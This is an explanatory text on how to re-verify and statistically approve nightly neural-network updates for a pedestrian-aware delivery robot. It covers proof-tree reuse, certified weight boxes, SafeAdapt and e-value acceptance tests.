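Suppose the nightly training changes only the speed controller's weight on $h_1$, from 0.5 to 0.51. Starting from scratch with interval bounds would again take seven calculations. But the four final pieces from the old proof still cover every distance, so the verifier can start with those. Their new bounds are 1.02, 1.53, 1.785 and 1.79 metres per second, all within the limit, so the new proof takes four calculations.

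If training changes the weight to 0.52 instead, the upper bounds for the last two pieces rise to 1.82 and 1.83, and both pieces fail. The network's actual top speed is 1.58 metres per second, which is still within the limit, and cutting each failing piece once more is enough to prove this. The proof then takes eight calculations instead of eleven.

Ugare and colleagues built IVAN, a tool that reuses proof trees in this way and also improves them. It measures how much each split tightened the bounds in the old proof, removes the splits that helped little, and favours the useful ones when it needs new splits. In the example, the first split, at three metres, did not help because the bound for the farther half stayed at 2. Without that split, the old proof has only three final pieces (one to four metres, four to 4.5, and 4.5 to five), so the update to 0.51 needs three calculations.

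They also prove how large a change the old tree can absorb when training alters only the last layer. For the speed controller, the limit is the smallest margin by which any piece passed, divided by the greatest length of the vector $(h_1, h_2)$:

$$\frac{1.8 - 1.75}{\sqrt{4^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.012$$

The change of 0.01 is within this limit, so the old tree was guaranteed to work. It needed extra cuts for the change of 0.02, which exceeds the limit.

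On five image classifiers with between 512 and 9,508 neurons, the benefit shrank as the changes grew:

| Change to the weights | Speed relative to starting afresh |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 16-bit integers | 1.87 to 4.43 times |
| Rounding to 8-bit integers | 1.25 to 2.02 times |
| Random change of up to 2% in every weight | 1.29 to 1.97 times |
| Random change of up to 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 times |
| Random change of up to 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 times |

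IVAN sped up hard proofs the most. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 seconds after IVAN pruned the old tree from 345 nodes to 28. Easy proofs sometimes took slightly longer because IVAN also had to store the tree.

A figure below one in the table means that reuse was slower than starting afresh. The old splits no longer suited the new network, and the verifier wasted time on them. At 10%, this happened for four of the five classifiers. Poor reuse makes verification slower but no less safe, because the final pieces still cover the whole input set and IVAN checks every one of them on the new weights. Ugare and colleagues consider even the 2% change larger overall than the changes fine-tuning usually causes. The robot's makers could measure the size of each night's change and start afresh when it is too big. They would also have to start afresh if they added or removed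 neurons, since IVAN requires both networks to have the same architecture.

### Verifying while the network learns

A robot that adapts during operation has seconds to verify an update, while one that retrains overnight has hours. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) combines three methods for speeding up verification.

The first method keeps the pieces from the previous proof and recomputes only their bounds, without searching for new cuts. The second replaces each weight with an interval and proves the property for every network whose weights stay inside those intervals. Suppose both output weights of the speed controller may vary between 0.49 and 0.51. The worst bound among the four pieces is then $0.51 \times 4 - 0.49 \times 0.5 = 1.795$ metres per second, so any update within those intervals is safe without another check.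 If the weights may vary between 0.48 and 0.52, the bound rises to 1.84 and the proof fails. Wider intervals allow larger weight changes but give looser bounds. Certified weight regions apply the same idea before training starts. The third method applies when only the last layer changes. The verifier stores the ranges of the earlier layers and recalculates only the final step.

Wei and Liu tested these methods on a task much like the delivery robot's. A network with 100 neurons in each hidden layer predicted a person's next three velocities from the last three, and learned from its errors at each of 100 time steps. The property to verify was that predicted speeds and accelerations stay within a set range. This property rules out absurd predictions, but a prediction within the range can still be wrong.

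Verifying each update from scratch took an average of 11.6 seconds. Keeping the pieces reduced this to 3.9 seconds, and adding weight intervals reduced it to 0.43 seconds. When only the last layer was learning, all three methods together took 0.12 seconds, compared with 11.4 seconds from scratch. The weights changed very little at each step, by about 0.0005 at most on Wei and Liu's measure. The speed-up fell when they made the changes up to five times larger.

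The proofs also did not cover every input. Wei and Liu sampled points from the input set and measured the share that lay in a piece the verifier had proved safe. The share was 93.7% when verifying from scratch and 93.1% with kept pieces and weight intervals. The faster methods therefore lost little coverage, but even verifying from scratch left about 6% of the inputs unproved.

Both studies compared their methods with the verifiers available at the time. IVAN's baseline for image classifiers ran on a CPU, so IVAN's speed-ups may not carry over to α,β-CROWN on a GPU. For a small controller that retrains overnight, a fresh proof may now be fast enough that there is no need to reuse the earlier one. Reuse still matters for properties that are hard to prove and for networks that learn continuously.

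According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version of the verifier NNV can analyse perturbations of a network's weights as well as its inputs. The competition's new specification format also allows one property to refer to several networks, so the makers could require, for example, that the candidate never commands a speed more than 0.1 metres per second above the incumbent's for the same input.

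If the proof fails or runs out of time, the simplest response is to keep using the old weights. Wei and Liu would stop the system and repair the network. A robot that has already adopted the new weights needs a simple, verified fallback controller that can take over.

### From the network to the vehicle

A limit on speed doesn't prove that the robot keeps its distance from people, because that depends on a sequence of decisions. The competition covers only open-loop verification, which checks single passes through a network. Closed-loop verification follows the controller and the vehicle together over time. It starts with a set of possible states, bounds the controller's commands, and uses a model of the vehicle's dynamics to find every state that could come next. Repeating this gives the *reachable set*, which contains all the states the system can reach from the starting set. If it contains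 no unsafe state, the system is safe for the period analysed.

Errors in the bounds build up with each repetition. Suppose a pedestrian stands still between 2 and 3 metres from the robot, which approaches and chooses a new speed once a second. The original speed controller first commands between 0.5 and 1 metre per second. Interval arithmetic gives a distance of 1 to 2.5 metres after one second and 0.25 to 2.5 metres after two, and the lower end of that second range would violate the half-metre specification. The true range after two seconds is 1.25 to 1.5 metres, because the robot moves faster only when it is farther away. Closed-loop verifiers reduce this problem with Taylor models, which describe each later state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small interval for the remaining error.

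Perception is harder to model than motion. The robot's controller receives a distance that another neural network estimates from camera images, and nobody has an exact formula for how a town square produces those images. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) instead treat the perception network's output as the true value plus an error, and use recorded trajectories to bound the error statistically. A symbolic verifier then computes the reachable set for every error within the bound.

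The system they consider has three parts:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), \qquad y_k = g(x_k) + v_k, \qquad u_k = h(y_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$ (such as position and speed), $g(x_k)$ is the quantity to be estimated, $v_k$ is the perception error, $y_k$ is the resulting estimate and $u_k$ is the controller's command. The method requires known dynamics $f$, a known and fixed controller $h$, and a set of trajectories that record both the true states and the estimates. With a chosen probability, the reachable sets then contain the true state at every step.

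Calibrating each time step separately would waste data. To get 95% confidence over 100 steps, the makers would have to allow a miss rate of only 0.05% at each step, which requires at least 1,999 trajectories. Earlier methods therefore calibrate on whole trajectories and let the bound vary with time. Geng and colleagues let it vary with the state instead, because errors often depend more on where the system is and what it is doing than on the time step. For example, a camera image may blur whenever the system moves at high speed.

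The proof for the speed controller depends on how the error in estimated distance varies with range. The controller brings the robot to a stop at an estimated distance of one metre. If the estimate could be 0.8 metres too long at any range, the robot might come within 0.2 metres of a standing pedestrian, and the proof would fail. If errors of 0.8 metres occur only beyond three metres, and nearer estimates are never more than 0.2 metres too long, the robot stays at least 0.8 metres away and meets the specification.

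Geng and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, to divide the state space into regions with tight error bounds. Each region has its own confidence level, and together the levels preserve the guarantee for the whole trajectory. When a reachable set crosses a boundary between regions, the verifier has to follow a separate branch for each error bound, and the number of branches can grow quickly. The verifier therefore merges overlapping branches, which makes the reachable set somewhat larger but keeps the calculation manageable.

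They tested the method on two systems. The first was Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. A perception network estimated the car's state from images, and a neural network controlled the car. The second was a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner and a conventional feedback controller. For both systems, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than with the best time-based bounds. Neither test involved people, and the assumption of known dynamics would be hard to meet in a town square, where pedestrians are part of the system. The delivery robot's makers would need to add a bound on how people move.

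### Which parts to redo after an update

If training changes only the perception network, the proof about the speed controller still holds, because it covers every distance from one to five metres, however that distance is estimated. The makers need new error bounds for the perception network, calibrated on fresh data. If the new bound in every region is no larger than the old one, the old reachable sets still cover everything the system can do. Otherwise the verifier must recompute them.

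A change to the controller has wider effects. The verifier has to repeat the proof about the network, perhaps starting from the old tree, and then recompute the reachable sets. The error bounds also lose their guarantee, even though the perception network is the same, because Geng and colleagues' trajectories come from a system with one fixed controller and a new controller leads the vehicle into different states. Calibrating by region helps because the bounds then depend less on how often the vehicle visits each region. But under a faster controller, the vehicle may spend more time in the part of a region where images blur most, and this policy-induced shift in the robot's perception would make the old data understate the error.

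A change to the vehicle itself, such as a heavier load, requires a new model of its dynamics, and therefore new reachable sets and trajectories.

Collecting the trajectories is likely to take longest. If the makers divide an overall miss rate of 5% equally among five regions, each region has a miss rate of 1%, which again requires at least 99 crossings, while the proof about the speed controller may take seconds. The robot would also have to make those crossings under a controller not yet certified, so the makers would need a closed test area or a fallback controller.

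## Certifying in advance a set of weights that updates may not leave

Wei and Liu's weight intervals let one proof cover many slightly different networks. The makers could apply this idea before training starts by certifying a region of weights once and forcing every update to stay inside it. The evidence would then apply to every later version in the region, whatever data or training method produced it. Zhou, Yang and colleagues explain in *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) that testing any change on a real robot takes repeated trials under noisy conditions. The delivery robot changes too often for such testing.

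### Forgetting how to be safe

Training a neural network on a new task may change the weights that an old task relied on, and the network can lose the old skill. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that learns to drive on snow in winter and must still be able to after a summer of further training. Safe behaviour can be lost in the same way, and nobody may notice until it is needed again.

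Elastic weight consolidation, a common remedy for forgetting, estimates how much each weight mattered to the old task and penalises changes to the important ones. But a large enough gain on the new task can outweigh any penalty. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on simulated robots, including a speed-limited runner that lost or regained a leg every million time steps. Existing methods generally failed to both stay within the safety limits and retain what was learned under earlier conditions, and penalties adapted to safety helped only partly.

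### A region where every network meets the requirement

Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling replace the penalty with a hard boundary. They define a *locally invariant domain* as a connected region $T$ of possible weights that contains the current weights and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\theta', x, y)\right] \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T$$

Here $\theta'$ is any set of weights in the region, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct answer, $\phi$ is a score for which lower is better, and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable average of $\phi$. For the robot's motion predictor, $\phi$ could be 1 when a pedestrian strays more than 0.8 metres from the predicted path and 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ could be 10%. Every predictor in the region would then miss at most one pedestrian in ten, so the 0.8-metre tube would remain valid from night to night without recalibration, as long as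 people kept behaving as they did in the data.

The current weights alone form a valid region, but that region permits no updates. The goal is therefore to certify the largest region possible. Finding the largest region is intractable if it can have any shape, so Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling mainly use boxes, which give each weight its own lower and upper limit.

Suppose a single neuron sets the robot's speed $v$ from the distance $x$ to the nearest pedestrian:

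$$v = \max(0,\; wx + b)$$

The incumbent has $w = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, so the robot stops at one metre and drives at 0.5 metres per second at two metres. The requirement is that it never exceeds 0.8 metres per second when a pedestrian is within two metres. Speed increases with distance, so it is enough to check two metres. If $w$ may move by up to $a$ in either direction and $b$ by up to $c$, the highest possible speed there is

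$$2(0.5 + a) + (-0.5 + c) = 0.5 + 2a + c$$

The box is safe if $2a + c \leq 0.3$. The largest such box has $a = 0.075$ and $c = 0.15$, which lets $w$ range from 0.425 to 0.575 and $b$ from −0.65 to −0.35.

Suppose the nightly training produces $w = 0.65$ and $b = -0.40$, which would give a speed of 0.9 metres per second at two metres. Projection moves these weights to the nearest point in the box by clipping each one to its limits, so $w$ becomes 0.575, $b$ stays the same, and the speed falls to 0.75 metres per second. Clipping after every training step, rather than once at the end, lets later steps adjust to the limits.

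A box also excludes some safe updates. With $w = 0.62$ and $b = -0.62$, the robot would drive at only 0.62 metres per second at two metres, but clipping would change $w$. A box that allowed $w = 0.62$ would also have to allow it with $b = -0.35$, which gives 0.89 metres per second. Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling's framework also permits zonotopes, shapes with slanted sides that could follow this trade-off between $w$ and $b$.

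### Searching for a useful box

A real network has too many weights for this calculation by hand. Interval bound propagation, applied to ranges of weights rather than ranges of inputs, gives an upper bound $\hat\phi(T)$ on the average score of every network in the box. It costs at most about four times as much as running the network normally. The search then looks for a balance between two goals in the expression

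$$\text{size}(T) + \lambda\left(\delta - \hat\phi(T)\right)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for breaking the requirement. The search uses a *primal-dual* method, which alternates between adjusting the box's limits to increase the whole expression and adjusting $\lambda$. It raises $\lambda$ when the bound exceeds $\delta$ and lowers it when the bound is below $\delta$. For the single neuron, with size measured as $\log a + \log c$, the search settles where $1/a = 2\lambda$ and $1/c = \lambda$. The bias can then move twice as far as the weight, because at two metres a change in the weight has twice the effect of an equal change in the bias.

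The search needs a smooth score, so for classifiers it replaces accuracy with the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The box it finds may also slightly violate the requirement. The guarantee therefore depends on a separate check of the finished box against the true requirement.

The largest box isn't necessarily the best one for learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling found that the search kept enlarging the limits on weights that hardly affected the output while leaving the most influential ones almost fixed. The most useful boxes appeared early, so they save several during the search and choose among them later. Using examples from the next task helps much more. In one test on handwritten digits, accuracy on the next task rose from 20% with an ordinary box to 73% when they used such examples to decide which 82.5% of the weights to freeze. Freezing weights without those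 examples raised accuracy to 39% at best.

### How much data the box needs

The definition uses an average over all future crossings, but the makers have only a sample. For a score between 0 and 1, Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling's finite-sample correction uses the same margin as the high-probability bound on the robot's tube. The measured bound $\hat\phi(T)$ must be at least $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/2N}$ below $\delta$, where $N$ is the number of crossings and $\beta$ is the accepted chance that the sample is misleading. With 1,000 crossings and $\beta = 0.05$, a 10% limit requires a measured bound of at most 6.1%. At the same $\beta$, meeting the 10% limit takes at least 150 crossings, and with only 150, a miss must be impossible in every one.

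At thirty crossings a day, collecting 150 takes five days. That is too slow for a certificate that expires every night but reasonable for one that covers every later predictor in the box. The sample can cover all those predictors because, for each crossing, the verifier bounds the worst result that any of them could give. The crossings must be independent and, like calibration data, unused in training. The makers must also keep them out of the search, which could otherwise find a box that suits only those crossings.

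The correction does not protect against a policy-induced shift, which a faster planner can cause even while the predictor stays inside its box.

### Boxes for successive tasks

Suppose the robot later has to cross tram tracks, where it must drive at 0.8 metres per second or more whenever the nearest pedestrian is at least three metres away. Training inside the first box gives $w = 0.54$ and $b = -0.58$, which meets both requirements. The makers then compute the largest box around these weights for the new requirement, which has $w$ between 0.50 and 0.58 and $b$ between −0.70 and −0.46. Weights in both boxes meet both requirements, so later updates must keep $w$ between 0.50 and 0.575 and $b$ between −0.65 and −0.46. This overlap has about a third of the first box's area.

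Each further task can only shrink the overlap, and eventually there may be no room left to learn. One remedy is to keep some data from every earlier task and compute a new box around the current weights that meets all the requirements. The new box can extend beyond the old one because it is certified separately.

Wołczyk and colleagues introduced this use of nested boxes. Their algorithm starts with a wide box and shrinks it until enough of the training examples are certain to stay correct. On images of clothing, a network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task, and one setting guaranteed that later training would never take it below about 90.5%, though only on the training images. The method excludes batch normalisation, a common type of layer that uses running averages of the network's internal signals, because nobody can bound in advance how those averages will change. The delivery robot's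 makers would have to freeze or bound such averages too, since clipping the weights would not control them.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling's method took 43 seconds for two successive digit tasks, including 13 to compute the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. Depth is a more serious limitation, because interval bounds loosen as they pass through more layers, and a deep network may get a box that leaves its early layers almost no room to change. In the experiments with a larger image network and with language models, only the final part of the system could change. The robot's makers could likewise freeze the camera network's feature-extracting layers and certify a box for the last layer.

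### SafeAdapt: from predictions to actions

A classifier's test images stay the same when its weights change, but a robot with new weights goes to different places. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, deal with this by requiring safe behaviour in every state where an unsafe action is possible, whether or not the robot normally goes there. SafeAdapt has three phases:

1. **Label.** Engineers write a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. A program then lists every critical state, meaning one with at least one unsafe action, together with its safe actions.
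2. **Certify.** Starting from a policy that is already safe on the old task, the primal-dual search finds a box of weights in which every policy chooses a safe action in every critical state.
3. **Train.** An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and reward, trains the policy on the new task. After each step, clipping returns the weights to the box.

Anisimov and colleagues call the box a *Rashomon set*, statisticians' term for a collection of different models that perform about equally well. The list in the first phase is complete, so it needs no finite-sample correction. A change in how often the robot visits each state can't invalidate the result. The engineers need to know which actions can lead directly to harm, but they don't need a full model of how the world responds to actions.

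The second phase needs a smooth test for whether the policy's most probable action is safe. SafeAdapt adds up the probabilities of all the safe actions. Suppose three of the four available actions are safe and their total probability is more than 3/4. Their average is then more than 1/4, so at least one of them has a probability above 1/4. The unsafe action has less than 1/4, so it can't be the most probable. The same argument with $M$ safe actions gives a threshold of

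$$\frac{M}{M+1}$$

This holds for any number of unsafe actions, because their combined probability is less than $1/(M+1)$. SafeAdapt sets one threshold for all critical states using the largest $M$ among them, which makes the test stricter than necessary in states with fewer safe actions.

Below the threshold, the total proves little about whether the policy will choose a safe action. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.15 and the unsafe one 0.30, the total is 0.70 and the policy chooses a safe action. If the safe actions have 0.24, 0.24 and 0.23 and the unsafe one 0.29, the total rises to 0.71 but the policy chooses the unsafe action. The search therefore has to keep the total above the threshold, not just increase it.

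### Results on small grids

Frozen Lake is a simulated grid in which an agent moves up, down, left or right towards a goal while avoiding holes in the ice. Anisimov and colleagues trained agents on one 4×4 lake, retrained them on another with the holes in different places, and then tested them on both. These are the averages over 10 random seeds:

| Retraining method | Old lake: critical states with a safe choice | Old lake: safe trajectories | Old lake: goal reached | New lake: goal reached |
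|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

All three methods learned the new lake, so testing only there would not have shown that two of them had forgotten how to stay safe on the old one. The unconstrained agents still chose safe actions in 88% of the old lake's critical states, but only 10% of their trajectories were safe, because a single wrong choice can put the agent in a hole.

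The differences persisted on another series of lakes, up to 8×8. SafeAdapt kept every old trajectory safe at every size. Elastic weight consolidation kept 30% safe on the smallest lake and 12% on the largest, and unconstrained training kept none safe. SafeAdapt's success rate on the new lake fell to 88% at the largest size, where both other methods still reached 100%. Anisimov and colleagues used the same network for every size, and a larger one might have done better.

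In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones on a 5×5 grid. All three methods had perfectly safe trajectories on the old task. The two without a certificate made unsafe choices in an average of 7% of critical states, but the agents never reached those states during the test. A road test of the delivery robot could miss the same kind of fault. With SafeAdapt, the agent stayed safe but lost much of its skill on the old task, where its reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91.

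Frozen Lake is easier than Poisoned Apple in one respect, because the agent's input includes which lake it is on, so it can learn different behaviour for each. In Poisoned Apple, the agent has to work out the difference from the positions of the apples.

### Where the guarantee stops

SafeAdapt's proof covers only the old task, so the method does nothing to stop the agent from falling into the new holes while it learns the new lake. The developers could label the new hazards as well, but they would first need a policy that is safe on both tasks, because a box can only surround a policy that already meets the requirement.

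The proof also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. A policy can pass the 3/4 threshold with an unsafe action at almost 25%, so an agent that chooses at random according to its probabilities, as many do during training, could still take that action often. (Other methods limit changes in the action probabilities themselves.)

The guarantee depends on the labels being correct. If the map omits a hole, the proof may certify a policy that leads the agent into it. The makers would need to recheck the labels whenever the old environment changes, and to keep both the labelling rule and the box's limits in the protected layer.

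Finally, the box may contain no good policy for the new task. Anisimov and colleagues prove only that clipping preserves safety, and some policies in the box may be unable to reach even the old goal. If training keeps pushing many weights against their limits while performance stops improving, a better policy may lie outside the box, where the certificate doesn't apply.

### What continuous navigation would require

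A town square has too many possible states to list, unlike a grid, but the makers could divide them into small cells and prove the requirement for each whole cell. One pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the robot might take four numbers. Dividing each number into 50 intervals gives 6.25 million cells for one pedestrian and about 39 trillion for two. A verifier can use larger cells where the proof is easy, but it has to bound the inputs and the weights together, which loosens the bounds. A network that outputs a speed directly doesn't need the 3/4 rule, because the verifier can compare the speed with a limit, as in the one-neuron example.

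The labels would also have to account for an action's later consequences. SafeAdapt assumes that every critical state has at least one safe action, but the delivery robot needs 1.05 metres to stop from full speed. If a pedestrian is standing 1.2 metres ahead at that speed, even braking will bring the robot closer than half a metre. The rule must therefore mark the earlier action that left no safe option. With walking pedestrians, it would mark any action other than braking when the robot is at full speed and someone is within the 3.95-metre reaction distance.

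*Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) certifies a box of weights together with a set of states that the system cannot leave while its weights stay in the box. The set must contain every starting state and no unsafe state. From any state in the set, every choice of weights in the box must lead to a state in the set. By induction, the system then stays safe forever. The paper's networks draw new weights at random as they run, so the proof allows the weights to change at every step, which would suit a robot that adapts during a crossing.

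A second neural network proposes a candidate set, and a verifier looks for a violation. Any violation becomes a training example for the next proposal. Lechner and colleagues certified controllers with 16 hidden neurons for three small problems, including one in which an agent moves sideways to avoid an approaching intruder. The search for that problem, which has three state variables, took two and a half to four minutes. They also sketched but did not test a learning loop that computes a box around the current policy, takes a training step, clips the result to the box and repeats.

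The method needs an exact model of how the state changes, and in the avoidance problem the intruder follows a fixed course. For the delivery robot, the proof would have to hold for every movement a pedestrian might make. A proof that covered any walk at up to two metres per second would remain valid if people changed how they react to the robot, provided they stayed within that speed, but it would require the same early braking.

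## Testing whether a proposed update should be accepted

A proof can show that every new motion predictor keeps some fixed property, but not that a new predictor is better than the current one. That depends on how people in the square walk, so the makers have to measure it. They can score both predictors on the same crossings, then decide whether the difference is too large to be due to chance.

### Why a higher score isn't enough

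The simplest rule is to adopt any candidate that scores higher than the current version on a set of test cases. Scores are noisy, so applying this rule every night will let some useless candidates through by chance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the rule on small language models while a second model repeatedly revised their instructions. Even when no real improvement was available, the rule led to 13 to 21 adopted changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

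Wu and colleagues simulated a program that repeatedly adjusts how finely it divides an interval when computing integrals. They ran 2,000 trajectories of 40 rounds each. With only a quick screen of each candidate change on eight tasks, 76.5% of the trajectories accepted at least one change that did not improve the program, and all of those trajectories included a change that made it worse. With a proper test after the screen, no trajectory accepted a non-improving change, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. This took about nine times as many paired evaluations. When they required more accurate integrals, the screen alone made no errors, so the extra testing had no benefit.

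An average can also hide what an update breaks. A predictor that corrects 100 of the incumbent's mistakes and makes 90 new ones scores better, but it is wrong about 90 pedestrians the incumbent got right. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found that with one language model, the simple rule accepted edits that broke 42.8% of the items the agent could already solve on a question-answering benchmark. Their rule counts wins and losses separately and rejects any edit that breaks more than a set fraction of solved items. It cut that figure to zero and gave the highest final score in all 20 combinations of benchmark and model.

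### A protocol for one update

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh required a statistical bound on a candidate's performance before it could replace the existing policy. Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machines (SGM) apply this idea to an open-ended sequence of updates, with a test in place of the Gödel machine's proof. For the delivery robot, the protocol would run like this:

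1. Propose. The nightly training produces candidates, and the makers screen them on development data.
2. Freeze. The makers choose one candidate and fix both versions, the score and the test.
3. Reserve. Before anyone sees a result, the system sets aside part of the error budget for this test.
4. Collect. Both versions process the same fresh crossings.
5. Decide. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if the evidence reaches the threshold set by step 3.
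6. Record. The system logs the outcome and the budget spent. The next training run starts from whichever version is now in use.

A predictor could score 1 on a crossing if the pedestrian stays inside the 0.8-metre tube and 0 otherwise. Both predictors can process the same recording, so each crossing gives a pair of scores. A crossing is a win if only the candidate scores 1, a loss if only the incumbent does, and a tie otherwise. Pairing helps because both predictors are tested on the same unusually difficult pedestrians.

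Passing the test doesn't show that the nightly training generally produces better predictors. To certify the training procedure, the makers would have to run it many times and compare the results.

Wu and colleagues ran two rounds of the protocol on an image classifier, with 25,000 paired images per test. The first candidate had 3,941 wins and 954 losses, so it replaced the incumbent. The second was 0.4 percentage points better on development data, but it had 401 wins and 405 losses in the test, so the incumbent stayed. This shows that the protocol works in practice, but two rounds provide little evidence about its long-run error rate.

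### E-values, and why the test can stop at any time

Crossings arrive slowly, so the makers would like to check the results each day and stop once the answer is clear. An ordinary significance test isn't valid when used this way. If someone tests at the 5% level after every crossing, the result will eventually look significant even if the two versions are equally good.

An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that avoids this problem. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the candidate is no better than the incumbent. One example is the money held by an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 euro and, before each crossing, bets half their money that the candidate will win. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, a loss multiplies it by 0.5, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better, wins are at most as likely as losses, so the gambler makes no profit on average.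 A large sum is therefore evidence that the candidate is better.

For a 5% chance of error, the candidate passes once the gambler reaches $1/0.05 = 20$ euros. Eight wins in a row are enough, since $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. With one loss along the way, the gambler needs ten wins.

To see why the error is at most 5%, suppose the candidate is no better, and let $p$ be the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 euros. A gambler who stops on reaching 20 euros has at least that much with probability $p$, and never less than zero, so their expected money is at least $20p$. They started with 1 euro and every bet was fair or worse, so their expected money is at most 1. Therefore $p \leq 1/20$. This result, known as Ville's inequality, covers reaching 20 euros at any time, so the makers can check as often as they like.

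The general form is

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda X_i)$$

where $X_i$ is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on crossing $i$, and $\lambda$ is the fraction bet, chosen before the result is known. The candidate passes at level $\alpha$ as soon as $E_n \geq 1/\alpha$. A poor choice of $\lambda$ can't raise the chance of a false acceptance, but it can make a good candidate fail. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, which had no ties, the gambler bet 20% each time. The money tended to shrink unless wins exceeded losses by more than about ten percentage points, even though any excess would have been an improvement.

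ZayxShawn used the half-money bet to test each candidate at the 5% level. In runs with one large improvement hidden among useless edits, the test accepted only the improvement and needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule. However, the 5% level applies to each candidate separately, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of tests.

### Why the budgets add up

SGM controls the error over the whole sequence of tests. Let $\alpha_k$ be the error level of the $k$-th test, and let $B_k$ be the event that the $k$-th candidate is no better than the incumbent but passes.

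1. The system fixes $\alpha_k$ and both versions before the test data arrive, so $P(B_k) \leq \alpha_k$ whatever happened in earlier tests.
2. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, even if the events depend on one another.
3. So if the levels sum to at most $\delta$, then

$$P(B_1 \text{ or } B_2 \text{ or } \dots) \;\leq\; \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots \;\leq\; \delta$$

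One suitable schedule is $\alpha_k = \delta/[k(k+1)]$. This equals $\delta/k - \delta/(k+1)$, so neighbouring terms cancel and the infinite sum is $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first test has a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The gambler would need 40 euros to pass the first test and 2,200 to pass the tenth.

If the score and the conditions stay the same, there is at least a 95% chance that performance never falls from one version to the next, however many updates the robot tries. The result doesn't guarantee improvement, because a system that rejects every update also satisfies it.

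The budget also can't correct a misleading score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that successive programs can each solve more tasks within a time limit than the one before, while solving fewer when there is no limit. The losses are all on tasks that take longer than the limit. If the robot's test scored only the first ten seconds of each crossing, candidates could keep passing while their performance after that got worse. The paper recommends occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

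### Small losses that accumulate

Some updates are worth adopting even if they predict no better, perhaps because they run faster. Engineers can use a non-inferiority test for these, which accepts a candidate if the evidence shows that it is not worse by more than a fixed margin. These small losses can add up. With a margin of 0.01, twenty correctly accepted updates could together reduce a predictor's coverage from 90% to almost 70%.

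A system's performance can gradually decline over a series of approved updates, which medical statisticians call *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this for medical software that keeps learning. Performance regularly declined under simple approval policies that had no error guarantee. Two policies that controlled the error rate limited the decline and could still approve most of the beneficial changes.

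SGM avoids the problem by accepting only strict improvements. If the robot's makers want to allow equally good updates, they could also compare each candidate with the original certified version, using one total margin that never resets.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, take another approach, which allows losses only if larger gains cover them. A harness is the prompts, code and tools around a language model, which itself stays fixed. Let $Z$ be the incumbent's failure rate, $L$ the amount by which a candidate raises the overall score through cases the incumbent fails, and $d$ the largest average change allowed on cases it handles well. The overall gain is then at least

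$$L - (1 - Z)\,d$$

For a predictor that fails on 10% of crossings, a candidate with $L = 0.04$ and $d = 0.03$ gains at least $0.04 - 0.9 \times 0.03 = 0.013$. The actual rule also subtracts allowances for estimation error. When several updates pass in sequence, their guaranteed gains add up.

This rule eventually rejects every candidate. A candidate can't repair more failures than there are, so $L$ can't exceed $Z$. With $d = 0.03$, no candidate can pass once the predictor fails on fewer than about 2.9% of crossings. Cai and colleagues give a second rule that can accept improvements beyond this point, because it measures each candidate's own losses instead of assuming the largest allowed. But they prove that any procedure needs more evaluations to confirm an improvement as performance approaches perfection.

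The first approach was tested on data-science coding problems, in a version that chooses among several candidate updates. Separate evaluations suggested that between 26% and 39% of the candidates met the target, depending on how the agent generated them. Only two of 288 passed validation, which used 48 tasks per context. Further runs on one rejected candidate supported a gain of at least 5.6 percentage points. With so little data, a strict test rejects many good updates.

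### When an update changes the test conditions

All these guarantees assume that the test data represent the conditions the candidate will face. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for controlling errors over a sequence of approvals required independent data from one unchanging source. The delivery robot's recordings also leave out any policy-induced shift, because they show people walking around the incumbent rather than the candidate.

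Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, adds a correction for this shift. The system, called SEA, runs both versions of an agent on the same tasks and computes a lower bound on the candidate's gain. It then subtracts

$$\varepsilon \times W_1$$

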